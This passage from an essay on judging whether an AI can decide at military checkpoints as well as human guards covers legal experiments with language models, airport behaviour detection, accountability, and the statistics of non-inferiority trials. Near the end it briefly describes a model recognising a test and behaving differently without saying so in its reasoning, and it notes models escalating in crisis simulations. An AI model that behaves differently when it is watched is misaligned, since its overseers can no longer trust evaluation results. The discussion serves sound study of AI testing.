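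In a second experiment, 61 federal judges had to decide which of two states' laws applied to a passenger badly hurt in a car accident. One state capped her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, a third of what the court had found she was owed. Sympathy again made no significant difference to the judges, who chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct 52 percent of the time. Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 chose the correct law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also chose it every time. The older GPT-4.1 chose it only 50 percent of the time.

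The judges seem to have been reluctant to apply the cap. It was the correct choice in 46 percent of their cases, but they applied it in 31 percent. They may have thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation. Posner and Saran doubt that all these decisions were errors, because half of the versions used a flexible legal standard that arguably allowed either answer.

Whether the machine or the human judged better depends on whether the facts about the defendant are relevant to the decision. A defendant's charm should not affect whether he goes to prison, and a judge who is swayed by it will treat two equally guilty people differently. But Posner and Saran point out that remorse might be evidence of the commander's state of mind, so ignoring it could be a mistake. Judges who bend a rule to avoid an injustice can also help the law develop. If a machine always follows the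 rules, its decisions depend more on whoever writes them. If the orders at a checkpoint say to fire on any car that ignores a signal, a machine that always obeys will kill more innocent drivers than a guard who is reluctant to shoot.

Models are not always consistent, despite the perfect scores in one experiment. Posner and Saran cite research in which older models, including GPT-4o, were asked which side should win a legal dispute. Some gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions when they were repeated. Someone also has to choose the model and word the question, and Pruss and Allen criticise the hope that language models can make judging more objective in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

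Neither experiment tested whether a model can work out what a defendant intended, because the facts were settled in advance and the dispute was about the law. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) comes closer, because its simulated jurors consider charges that depend on whether someone acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently. It notes that earlier tests of verdict prediction in common-law systems had not considered this. But its cases are still written, like the powder stories.

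### Looking for intent at airports

American airports have used people to try to detect intent directly. In October 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing a programme called SPOT, in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception that might reveal "mal-intent", a term used by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The officers sent some passengers for extra screening. By 2012 there were about 3,000 of these officers.

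In 2010 GAO reported that the TSA had introduced SPOT across the country without validating its scientific basis, and that there was no consensus among scientists that behaviour detection was reliable for finding terrorists. The programme continued, and by the time of GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) it had cost about $900 million since 2007. GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found, much as Bond and DePaulo had, that people detect deception little or no better than chance. It recommended limiting the programme's funding. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, disagreed, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis of the signs.

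A later GAO audit examined the TSA's evidence for a revised list of 36 signs. The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind* reports that GAO found only 3 of the 178 sources the TSA cited to be valid evidence, and no valid evidence for 28 of the signs. Those 28 signs could still be useful, but thousands of officers were judging strangers' intentions without anyone knowing whether their judgements were accurate.

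Experience could not have taught the officers much, again because of selective labels. An officer who waves a passenger through will almost never find out what that person was planning. If he picks out a nervous passenger and the search finds nothing, he can tell himself that the passenger changed his mind.

An airport can fix part of this more easily than a court can, by also searching passengers at random and comparing the results. The Department of Homeland Security did this in a 2011 study and reported that SPOT picked out more high-risk travellers than random selection did, though GAO found serious flaws in the data and methods. The study counted outcomes such as false documents, prohibited items and arrests. Someone with a forged passport has a good reason to look nervous but may not be planning an attack, and attackers are so rare that a study like this would be unlikely to include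 one.

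## Is doing as well as a human the right standard?

The TSA sent thousands of officers to look for dangerous passengers before anyone had shown that the officers could find them. Heller would not let a state deploy autonomous weapons this way. Under his relational standard, a state may use such a weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as human soldiers do. Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, so it may not use the weapon if the evidence is inconclusive.

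*Beyond the Ban* explains how researchers could compare machines with soldiers by listing the mental tasks that a legal rule requires, measuring how well each performs them, estimating how much each could improve, and working out where each does better. In one example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy recently attacked. An observer has to recognise that their clothes are ordinary, that they wear no fighters' insignia, that they are cutting grass and not digging trenches, and that the sickles are not rifles. Soldiers are at a disadvantage in identifying the sickles, because people holding a gun are more likely to see one in somebody else's hands.

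The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already gone further, arguing that if autonomous weapons could save innocent lives, using them might be "a moral requirement". *Beyond the Ban* lists six reasons for his optimism. A machine has no instinct to protect itself, so it can wait for more information. It will eventually have better senses than a person, it feels no fear or hatred, and it can combine more information faster. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, it does not ignore evidence that contradicts an expected story. It can also report war crimes by the soldiers it works with.

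Arkin made this case long before today's general-purpose models, and not all of it applies to them. GPT-5.2 presumably felt no fear in Payne's nuclear crises, but it still escalated under a deadline. Claude mistook the flower on the suitcase for a familiar problem, much as the *Vincennes* crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. A machine's lack of human weaknesses is a reason to test it, but testing may reveal different weaknesses.

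### Is it unfair to ask more of a machine?

Dombrovszki (2021) argues in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that critics apply a double standard to these weapons. Self-driving cars can also malfunction, be hacked and kill bystanders, yet philosophers mostly welcome them, partly because human error causes more than 90 percent of traffic accidents. Dombrovszki doubts that recognising a uniformed soldier is harder than driving through a city, where a car must understand a policeman's hand signals and cope with people who break the rules.

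People seem to judge machines more harshly. Bo, whose objections to Heller come next, cites research on medical errors in which people tolerated fewer mistakes from AI than from humans. But if a human and a machine wrongly kill the same number of people in the same circumstances, the harm to the victims is the same.

But the comparison with cars leaves out enemies, who, unlike pedestrians, may study a machine's software to find out how to make it fail. Dombrovszki acknowledges that fighters hide and mislead, but replies that everyone has an interest in a clear distinction between soldiers and civilians. An attacker dressed as a civilian benefits from blurring that distinction. Dombrovszki also assumes that autonomous weapons would rarely endanger civilians because they would operate only in militarised zones, an assumption that would not hold at a checkpoint. It is reasonable to hold a machine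 to a higher standard than a human guard if it faces risks that the guard doesn't, or creates new ones.

### Can anyone make the comparison?

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) asks how anyone can compare machine and human errors in targeting when there are no statistics on the human ones. States haven't agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unacceptable. A weapon's measured accuracy also depends on the sample its makers used and may not hold in the next battle.

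Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that militaries have extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. The psychological research is useful, but shooting accuracy measures only aim. *Beyond the Ban* also cites a finding that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Like the figures on friendly fire, this is a share of casualties, not an error rate.

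Heller's other reply is better. Nobody can train or test a soldier for every situation, so doubts about testing apply to people too. Machines can practise far more often, and their testers don't have to recreate the fear of death, which no exercise can recreate for a soldier. But testers still have to recreate the dust, the local customs and an enemy who is trying to fool the machine.

Machines have even less of a record in the field. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. Armies could collect the missing figures, so Bo's objection doesn't refute the relational standard. But Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, and without those figures no state can yet meet his standard for a decision like the checkpoint guard's.

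### Which human?

Whether a machine does "as well as human soldiers" depends on which humans it would replace. In the faster Denver test, error rates ran from about 7 percent for a fairly good officer to about 22 percent for a fairly poor one. A machine that was wrong 12 percent of the time on the same test would make about 45 percent fewer mistakes than the weaker officer but about 70 percent more than the stronger one.

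The fair comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the job, provided the army has selected, trained and rested that person as well as it reasonably can. Heller's exhausted recruit is more realistic than an ideal soldier, but comparing a machine with that recruit would let an army justify using the machine by neglecting its guards. The tired infantrymen in the fatigue experiment erred 48 percent of the time. A machine that erred 45 percent of the time would do better, but the army should let its soldiers rest instead of buying the machine. The machine should also have to meet a minimum standard, because some jobs may be too hard for either a person or a machine to do acceptably.

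The guard might also have a machine to help him. Bo argues that armies mostly combine people and machines, so their errors are linked and there is often no real choice between them. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* reaches a similar conclusion from the way armies test equipment. Even a rifle's reliability varies, since it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if its owner keeps it clean. The article recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones.

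A machine that judges better than an unaided human may still do worse than a human who sees its advice. Suppose a guard is wrong 15 percent of the time, a machine 12 percent, and a guard who sees the machine's estimate 9 percent. Letting the machine decide would then lead to a third more mistakes than letting it advise the guard. The combination could also do worse than the machine alone, because people sometimes ignore good advice. In Dane County, the judge was no more accurate when he had seen the risk score.

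Heller says we want humans in the loop unless we can trust the machines. That overlooks that both may be fairly good but make different mistakes, so an army has to test the guard alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

### The same mistake at every checkpoint

A guard and a machine with the same average error rate can pose very different risks. An essay in Common Dreams (2021) points out that both will make errors, and that the differences between those errors are what matters.

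Suppose an army runs 1,000 checkpoints, and 100 harmless drivers pass through each one every day. Each guard wrongly judges 1 percent of them hostile, at random and independently of the other guards. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day. Now suppose the army replaces the guards with copies of one model that always judges drivers towing a trailer hostile and is right about everyone else. If 1 percent of the drivers tow a trailer, there are still 1,000 false alarms a day.

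A farmer who tows a trailer has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time he passes human guards. The model raises a false alarm every time he passes, but never does for most drivers. On market day in a farming district, when 20 percent of the cars have trailers, the model raises about 20 false alarms per 100 drivers, while the guards still raise about one.

A second opinion also helps less when the judge is a model. Suppose two guards each misjudge 1 harmless driver in 100, independently of each other. If the army acts only when both think a driver is hostile, it will act against 1 harmless driver in 10,000. With two copies of the model, it will still act against 1 in 100, because the copies always agree.

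The same is true of missed attackers, except that attackers can choose how they look. Suppose the guards and the model each miss 1 attacker in 100, but the guards' misses are random, while the model misses only attackers with a child seat in the back of the car. The attackers could send unarmed men through with different cars and loads until they found out about the child seat. From then on, every attacker could get past the model at every checkpoint. The guards would still stop 99 in 100, because an attacker who gets past a guard by luck learns no trick that he can pass on. If the model is commercially available, the attackers can also look for its weaknesses at home.

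Real guards' errors are not independent either. Guards have the same training, hear the same rumours and may all use the same misleading hand signal. One in five of the Canadian officers shot the same bystander. A shared error also has an advantage, because someone who keeps records will notice 1,000 false alarms a day about trailers, and engineers may be able to correct every copy of the AI at once, faster than anyone could correct 1,000 guards. But the army has to find the weakness before the enemy does, and it can't locate it from a high average score.

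### Does it matter that a machine cannot understand killing?

For some critics, no error rate would be low enough. Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, argue that killing is a morally meaningful act only for humans. In their view, a machine does not understand what a life is worth or what a violent death is like, so it must not have the power to choose whom to kill. They admit that humans are flawed, but say the laws of war were written for flawed humans. They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith".

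The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a similar point with a thought experiment, which Dombrovszki quotes. A sociopath joins the army in a just war. He obeys every order and kills only lawful targets, but other people's suffering means nothing to him. They argue that anyone who finds it wrong to send him into battle should also object to autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki replies that self-driving cars must also sometimes make decisions about life and death. Concern about outcomes would also lead many people to distrust the sociopath, because they would expect him to do something terrible when nobody was looking.

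One of Heller's two answers is that the humans who chose the kinds of target made the decision to kill, and the machine only carries out their rules. This works for a missile that homes in on radars, but less well for a general-purpose model ordered to fire on anyone it judges to be an attacker. The commander has decided that attackers should die, but the model still has to judge whether this driver is an attacker.

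His other answer is that if machines killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them would mean accepting more deaths so that humans could do the killing. Heller also complains that his critics don't say what evidence would change their minds, while evidence could prove his own prediction wrong. Schwarz and Renic do make some testable claims, such as that poor data will make these systems brittle and biased, but their moral objection does not depend on test results.

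An innocent driver with his children in the car would probably prefer whichever guard was less likely to shoot them by mistake. That is a strong argument for Heller when the difference in accuracy is large. When it is small or uncertain, a person's understanding of what he is doing seems a good reason to leave the decision with him. But people who kill from a distance may understand less of what they are doing. In Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, an engineering student suggests that if remote controls weaken the operator's moral sense, removing him from the decision might solve the problem.

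The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shares the moral objection, and on 3 December published a post titled *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. Its main legal argument, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is that the human who decides to launch an attack must judge whether it is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement. The paper agrees with Heller that there is always such a human. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know whom it will strike, or exactly when and where, so they must be sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. The ICRC considers this difficult if not impossible when the targets are people, who may surrender or be wounded a moment before the strike.

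A commander who posts a guard doesn't know whom the guard will shoot either. But the guard must also obey the law, and can reconsider when the driver raises his hands. A model that keeps watching could reconsider too, perhaps more reliably than a frightened guard. The ICRC would answer that a machine's output is not a legal judgement, however accurate it is. If the ICRC is reading the law correctly, meeting Heller's standard is not enough to make the weapon lawful.

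### Mercy

Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, accept for the sake of argument that machines could obey the law perfectly. They still object, because international humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack lawful targets but generally doesn't require it. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of pity, confusion or a whim. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer describes soldiers who had a defenceless enemy in their sights, in one case a naked man, and did not shoot. Machines programmed to attack every lawful target would routinely use as much violence as the law allows.

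Suppose human soldiers meet 100 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully kill. The soldiers kill 90 and spare 10, but also kill 5 civilians by mistake. Machines in the same position kill all 100 fighters and only 2 civilians. The machines are better at telling fighters from civilians, but 102 people die instead of 95. The machines would still be the better choice under a standard based only on compliance with the law.

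Shany and Shereshevsky also think human dignity depends on choice. As long as a person holds the weapon, he may change his mind, and his target can hope that he will. In their view, the outcome with a machine is settled in advance.

Heller answers that compassion is irrelevant to compliance with international humanitarian law, that it can have bad results, and that fear and anger do more harm in war than compassion does good. He may be right that the harm is greater, but nobody has counted the people whom soldiers spared out of compassion. One of his own aims is to reduce unnecessary suffering among combatants, so he has some reason to count them.

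An army could also program restraint, for example by telling a machine to hold fire unless the enemy is an immediate threat. The machine might then be more merciful than most soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that anyone plans to do it. But a commander could cancel the restraint in every machine with one order, whereas 1,000 soldiers would each have to comply. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that machines might reduce suffering so much that using them would be justified anyway. Their argument therefore raises the standard a machine has to meet, but not so high that no machine could meet it.

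They generally don't object to decision-support systems, because the operator can still refuse, and they think even a constrained choice is enough. The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each target had that choice but hardly had time to find a reason for mercy. At a checkpoint, mercy matters less than accuracy, since almost every driver is innocent and needs the guard to recognize that.

### Who answers for a mistake?

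A guard who honestly mistakes an innocent driver for an attacker and shoots him has probably not committed a war crime, because attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional. Heller therefore argues that machines would not create a new gap in accountability. In Bo's summary of his view, the gap with machines matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

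Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that AI could widen it. An attack already involves many people, each of whom can blame someone else. AI adds programmers, testers and the people who label its training data. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir denied responsibility for the data its software used. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Bo notes that as automated systems took over more of the flying in aviation, investigators went on blaming the pilots. She expects war-crimes law to focus more on failures of supervision and on risks that people should have foreseen. When she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting.

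Heller is probably right that criminal trials would seldom distinguish the guard from the machine. But an army can also question a guard, retrain him or give him another job, and he knows this when he decides whether to fire. Removing a model from one checkpoint is harder, because the same model is running at the other 999. Its commanders would have to doubt it at every checkpoint, which gives them a strong reason to call the shooting an isolated mistake.

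### When force becomes cheap

The relational standard compares one decision with another, but a cheaper guard may lead an army to make more decisions. Suppose an army has 10 checkpoints, each of which wrongly kills one driver a year. Machines halve that rate, but because they need no sleep or pay, the army runs 40 checkpoints instead of 10. The number of innocent drivers killed each year doubles from 10 to 20, even though each machine wrongly kills half as many as a human guard did. The extra checkpoints may also stop attacks, so the army isn't necessarily wrong to open them, but it can't decide whether to do so by testing the machine.

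The same could happen with whole wars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes new weapons intended to take many humans off the battlefield. A government that expects few of its own soldiers to die may find it easier to start a war. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics understate it. If the machines also killed fewer civilians, going to war would become easier still. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Dombrovszki says that anyone who accepts the objection should oppose nearly all new military technology.

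That shows the problem is old, but it could still be large. Until now, armies have needed people to fight, and the number of people has limited how much fighting they could do. Keeping a person in the loop may not preserve that limit. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people working with Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

### Does a tested AI deserve more trust than an untested human?

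A tested machine sometimes deserves more trust than an untested guard, depending on how well it did on the test. We can estimate the guard's error rate from the results of similar guards. If they are wrong 15 percent of the time, 15 percent is the best guess for him. A machine that was wrong 10 percent of the time on the same scenes, under the same time limit, would deserve more trust than the guard as a judge of those scenes. If it was wrong 20 percent of the time, the guard would deserve more trust.

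The best argument for the machine is that it has been tested. Testers can run it through thousands of scenarios, find out where it fails and test it again, and fatigue and grief won't affect its judgment at a checkpoint. Preferring an untested human guard because no one has recorded his mistakes would reward the army for not testing him.

The argument for the human guard is that a machine's tests cover only the cases its testers thought of, and an enemy may already have found one they missed. Human failings are familiar. The guard can also refuse an order, spare someone he could lawfully kill, and explain himself afterwards.

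A good test result can justify trusting the machine's estimate over the guard's in conditions like those of the test. Letting the machine fire requires more evidence, because its errors may then repeat at every checkpoint, and nobody on the spot will be able to stop them. If the evidence justifies trusting only the estimate, the army can give it to the guard and measure whether he does better with it. The army would then have to test the guard too, which it could do even without a machine.

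## How much testing would show that an AI judges at least as well as a human?

An army that wants to compare a guard with a machine has to decide how many drivers to show them. The smallest useful test is one in which the machine makes no mistakes. Suppose it misjudges a share *p* of drivers, and each driver is independent of the others. The chance that it judges *n* drivers in a row correctly is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below *p*, the army needs enough drivers to push that chance down to 5 percent:

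(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The machine must judge 2,995 drivers without a mistake to show that it misjudges fewer than 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to show that it misjudges fewer than 1 in 10,000. The number of drivers needed is approximately 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3.

Being "95 percent confident" means only that a machine with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the test one time in 20. If the army gives that machine up to five tries, with new drivers each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to 23 percent.

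A good machine can also often fail this test. One that misjudges 1 driver in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of judging 2,995 drivers without a mistake. The army can allow a few mistakes if it decides this beforehand and tests more drivers. It needs about 4,700 drivers to allow one mistake and 6,300 to allow two.

### A machine against a guard

Guards make mistakes too, so a machine could fail a test like this and still be better than the guard. A trial can show that the machine's error rate is no more than a tolerated amount above the guard's, though it can't prove that the two rates are exactly equal. Medical researchers use this kind of trial, called a non-inferiority trial, to compare a new drug with an established one.

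Suppose guards misjudge 5 percent of drivers, and the army will tolerate a machine that is up to one percentage point worse. It wants a machine that is a full point worse to have only a 5 percent chance of passing (one-sided 5 percent significance), and a machine that is exactly as good as the guards to have an 80 percent chance (80 percent power). Each side then has to judge

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 5,900 drivers.

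The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The product 0.05 × 0.95 measures how much luck affects each judgement, and the 2 accounts for luck on both sides. The tolerated shortfall, 0.01, matters most because the formula squares it. Reducing it from one percentage point to half a percentage point raises the requirement to about 23,500 drivers per side.

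The trial needs fewer drivers if the machine is really better than the guards. If its true error rate is 4 percent, about 1,300 drivers per side are enough to show that it is less than one percentage point worse than they are. Having guards and machine judge the same drivers also reduces the number needed, if they tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong about the same 2 percent of drivers, and each is wrong about another 3 percent that the other gets right, the trial needs only about 3,700 drivers.

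### Two kinds of mistake

A single error rate can hide a large difference. In this invented example, half the drivers in the test are attackers, and the guards and the machine have the same overall error rate.

| | Guards | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless drivers judged hostile | 5% | 9% |
| Attackers judged harmless | 5% | 1% |
| Overall error rate in the test | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless drivers judged hostile, per million cars on the road | 49,990 | 89,982 |
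| Attackers missed, per million cars on the road | 10 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

The last two rows use the earlier rate of 1 attacker in 5,000 cars. On a real road, the machine would stop eight more attackers and wrongly judge about 40,000 more people hostile. That might be an improvement if the guard only signals to those people again, but not if he shoots them.

The army therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of mistake. Bo argues that avoiding false positives is about as important as avoiding false negatives, because the law of war balances military necessity against humanity. The two limits can still differ, because in a million cars, one percentage point of false positives means misjudging about 10,000 innocent drivers, while one point of false negatives means missing two attackers.

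Separate limits also make the trial bigger. With 5,900 harmless drivers and 5,900 attackers, a machine as good as the guards would have an 80 percent chance of passing each half but only about a 64 percent chance of passing both. Raising the chance of passing both to 80 percent takes about 8,000 of each. Collecting 8,000 attackers from real traffic would require watching 40 million cars, so testers will have to stage nearly all of the attacks.

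### What happened with driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars faced this problem before armies did. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, by the failure-free formula. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

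Real fleets will eventually kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. If the rate is 20 percent lower, showing this with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. If it is only 5 percent lower, it takes 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting a 20 percent lower injury rate would take 161 million miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public started using them.

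That seems to have been right, since most of the good evidence on Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, comes from cars that were already operating without a driver. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded one city at a time.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. It sorts crashes into 11 types and compares the rate of each with a human benchmark drawn from police reports and state mileage figures. According to Human Progress, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92 percent fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82 percent fewer involving cyclists.

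IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), an outside study, found a smaller reduction. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had. If chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would probably be between 59 and 75 percent.

Crash counts were also hard to compare because companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Researchers at IIHS reviewed 736 reports on driverless and supervised cars from several companies and estimated that an ordinary person would have told the police about only 22 percent of the crashes. Without this adjustment, the comparison would have made the cars look much worse than they were. An army would need to make a similar adjustment if its machines logged every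 wrong judgement and its guards reported only the ones that hurt someone.

EVwire reports Waymo's own count of more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 48. But at the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed only two or three people over that distance, too few for a useful comparison of deaths alone. The case that Waymo's cars save lives therefore still depends partly on the assumption that fewer serious injuries mean fewer deaths. That seems reasonable for cars, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be at a checkpoint.

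### A machine against doctors

Medicine has the closest thing to a head-to-head trial of judgement. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians on simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

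With a gap of 47 points, about 15 cases per side would have been enough to rule out luck. How closely the test resembled a doctor's work matters more. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of an earlier version of the study. The player reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file plays the patient and the laboratory, and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it. When a player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was a waste of time.

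An army could copy several of the precautions that Nori and colleagues took. They kept the 56 most recent cases hidden while they developed the system, partly because the models were less likely to have been trained on those cases. Another language model graded the diagnoses, and physicians checked 112 of its grades and disagreed with five.

The conditions still differed from a hospital's. As EconoTimes points out, the physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could normally consult, and the study did not measure whether any patient got better. Real patients also forget things and give vague answers. The physicians gained 14 points from having references, which shows how much a human baseline depends on the rules of the test. If an army tested its guards without the binoculars or the interpreter they normally have, the comparison would likewise favor the machine.

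Another *Science* study, from April, used records of real emergency patients. Researchers in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model at three points between arrival and admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where some of that work took place. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and physicians will assess them independently. An army could similarly have a machine record its judgment of each driver without showing that judgment to the guard.

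### What can make a good result misleading

The sample sizes above assume that the test drivers are like the ones the machine will meet. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment fits it more closely to Europe, so it may fail in the tropics even though its training included them. Waymo's cars show a milder version of this problem: their advantage over human drivers was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. The best protection is to run the machine silently at the actual checkpoint. But an army can't do that in a war that hasn't started, and a silent run can't show how drivers would respond to a machine that was in charge.

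Someone also has to decide which drivers were really hostile. If the army relies on experts to label video clips, their mistakes can easily distort the result by more than a one-point margin. Suppose the labels are wrong for 3 percent of drivers, and the guards and the machine each actually misjudge 5 percent. If the machine learned from the same experts and repeats all their mistakes, the test will count those answers as correct and put its error rate at 2 percent. If the guards share only a third of the experts' mistakes, their measured error rate will be 6 percent. The machine would then appear to make a third as many mistakes as the guards, even though they are equally accurate.

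Actors avoid this problem, because the tester tells each of them what to intend. They are also the best source of attackers, because real ones are so rare on the road. But an actor pretending to hide a bomb is not afraid of dying and may not know how a real attacker would behave.

The formulas give too small a sample when cases resemble each other. Twenty drivers filmed at one checkpoint on one afternoon share the same light, road and local customs, so a machine that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* measures how strongly errors within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. With groups of 20 and an *r* of only 0.1, the trial needs about 17,000 drivers per side instead of 5,900. Filming one or two drivers at each of several thousand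 checkpoints would avoid most of this increase, but few armies have that many. If each guard judges 100 drivers, the guards' judgements also form groups.

A measured miss rate stops being valid once attackers find a trick like the child seat in the earlier example. An army can pay a team to look for such tricks by attacking its own checkpoint, and give the team a copy of the model and plenty of time. Engineers can fix any trick the team finds. If it finds none, the army has learned that this team failed in the time it had, and no formula can turn that into an error rate against a cleverer or more patient enemy.

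A larger test doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test. If half the cars in the test carry attackers, the model can tell that it isn't seeing real traffic, since no real road has that many. Testers could hide a few staged attackers in ordinary traffic, as airports send staff with fake bombs through security, but it would take years to reach 8,000 attackers. They'd also have to disconnect any weapon the model controls, which it might notice. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but it may recognise a test without writing that down.

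Trial results also go out of date. A trial covers only the version of the model tested, and the next version may have lost an ability or gained a fault. The safest policy is to repeat the whole trial after every change, but a supplier that updates its model monthly would then need 12 trials a year with 16,000 drivers each. Reusing the same drivers would take less work, but developers who see the results will gradually fit the model to those drivers. Freezing the model doesn't solve the problem either, because the traffic and the attackers keep changing.

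Repeated trials can also miss a slow decline. If the army compares each version only with the one before and allows it to be one percentage point worse, five updates could raise the error rate from 5 percent to 10 percent without any version failing. Comparing every version with the guards prevents this.

### Why war is harder to measure than traffic

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, and IIHS says this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. Armies have much the same problem because they record strikes and shots, but hardly ever how many people a soldier looked at and left alone. Without that number, ten mistaken shootings could be ten errors in 200 judgements or in 200,000.

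The outcomes are also less clear than those of car crashes, which usually leave a damaged car and someone to ask about it. After a shooting, the driver may be dead and his car burnt out, and the investigators may belong to the army that shot him. A driver the guard let through may have been an attacker who lost his nerve. Even a search shows only what he was carrying, so a farmer with a legal rifle and a gunman on his way to an ambush could look the same in the records.

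Nobody could ethically run a randomized trial of decisions to shoot, as researchers do with medical treatments. But errors are easier to measure at a checkpoint than on most of the battlefield, because the army can count every car, search some at random, and record the guard's and the machine's judgments before each search. This would give reasonable estimates of false positives. False negatives would remain uncertain, because 10,000 random searches would find only about two attackers.

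### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so serious that they must be rarer than any practical test can show. Two 1993 papers made this argument about software that lives depend on, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London. Flight-control software, for example, may need a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion hours. By the failure-free formula, proving that takes about three billion hours of running without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one computer.

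Running several differently written programs and letting them vote does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers can multiply the programs' failure rates only if the programs fail independently, and that proving independence at such low rates also takes impossibly long tests. Littlewood and Strigini found that if all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. By that estimate, a machine that has guarded a road for a year without error would have about a 50 percent chance of doing so for another year.

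A few thousand cases are enough for an army to measure how often a model misjudges a single driver, because such errors are not that rare. But a fault shared by every copy of the model could make them all fire on the same day and cause a massacre. The army would need about 300 years without such a massacre to show, by experience alone, that the yearly chance of one is below 1 percent.

However, nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that no one would build a car without first taking many precautions. The researcher and colleagues revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, asking how much safe driving adds to the confidence that those precautions already justify. They concluded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

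Suppose a machine is either sound and fails in 1 case in 10,000, or has a hidden flaw and fails in 1 case in 500. Suppose also that it handles 1,000 cases without a failure.

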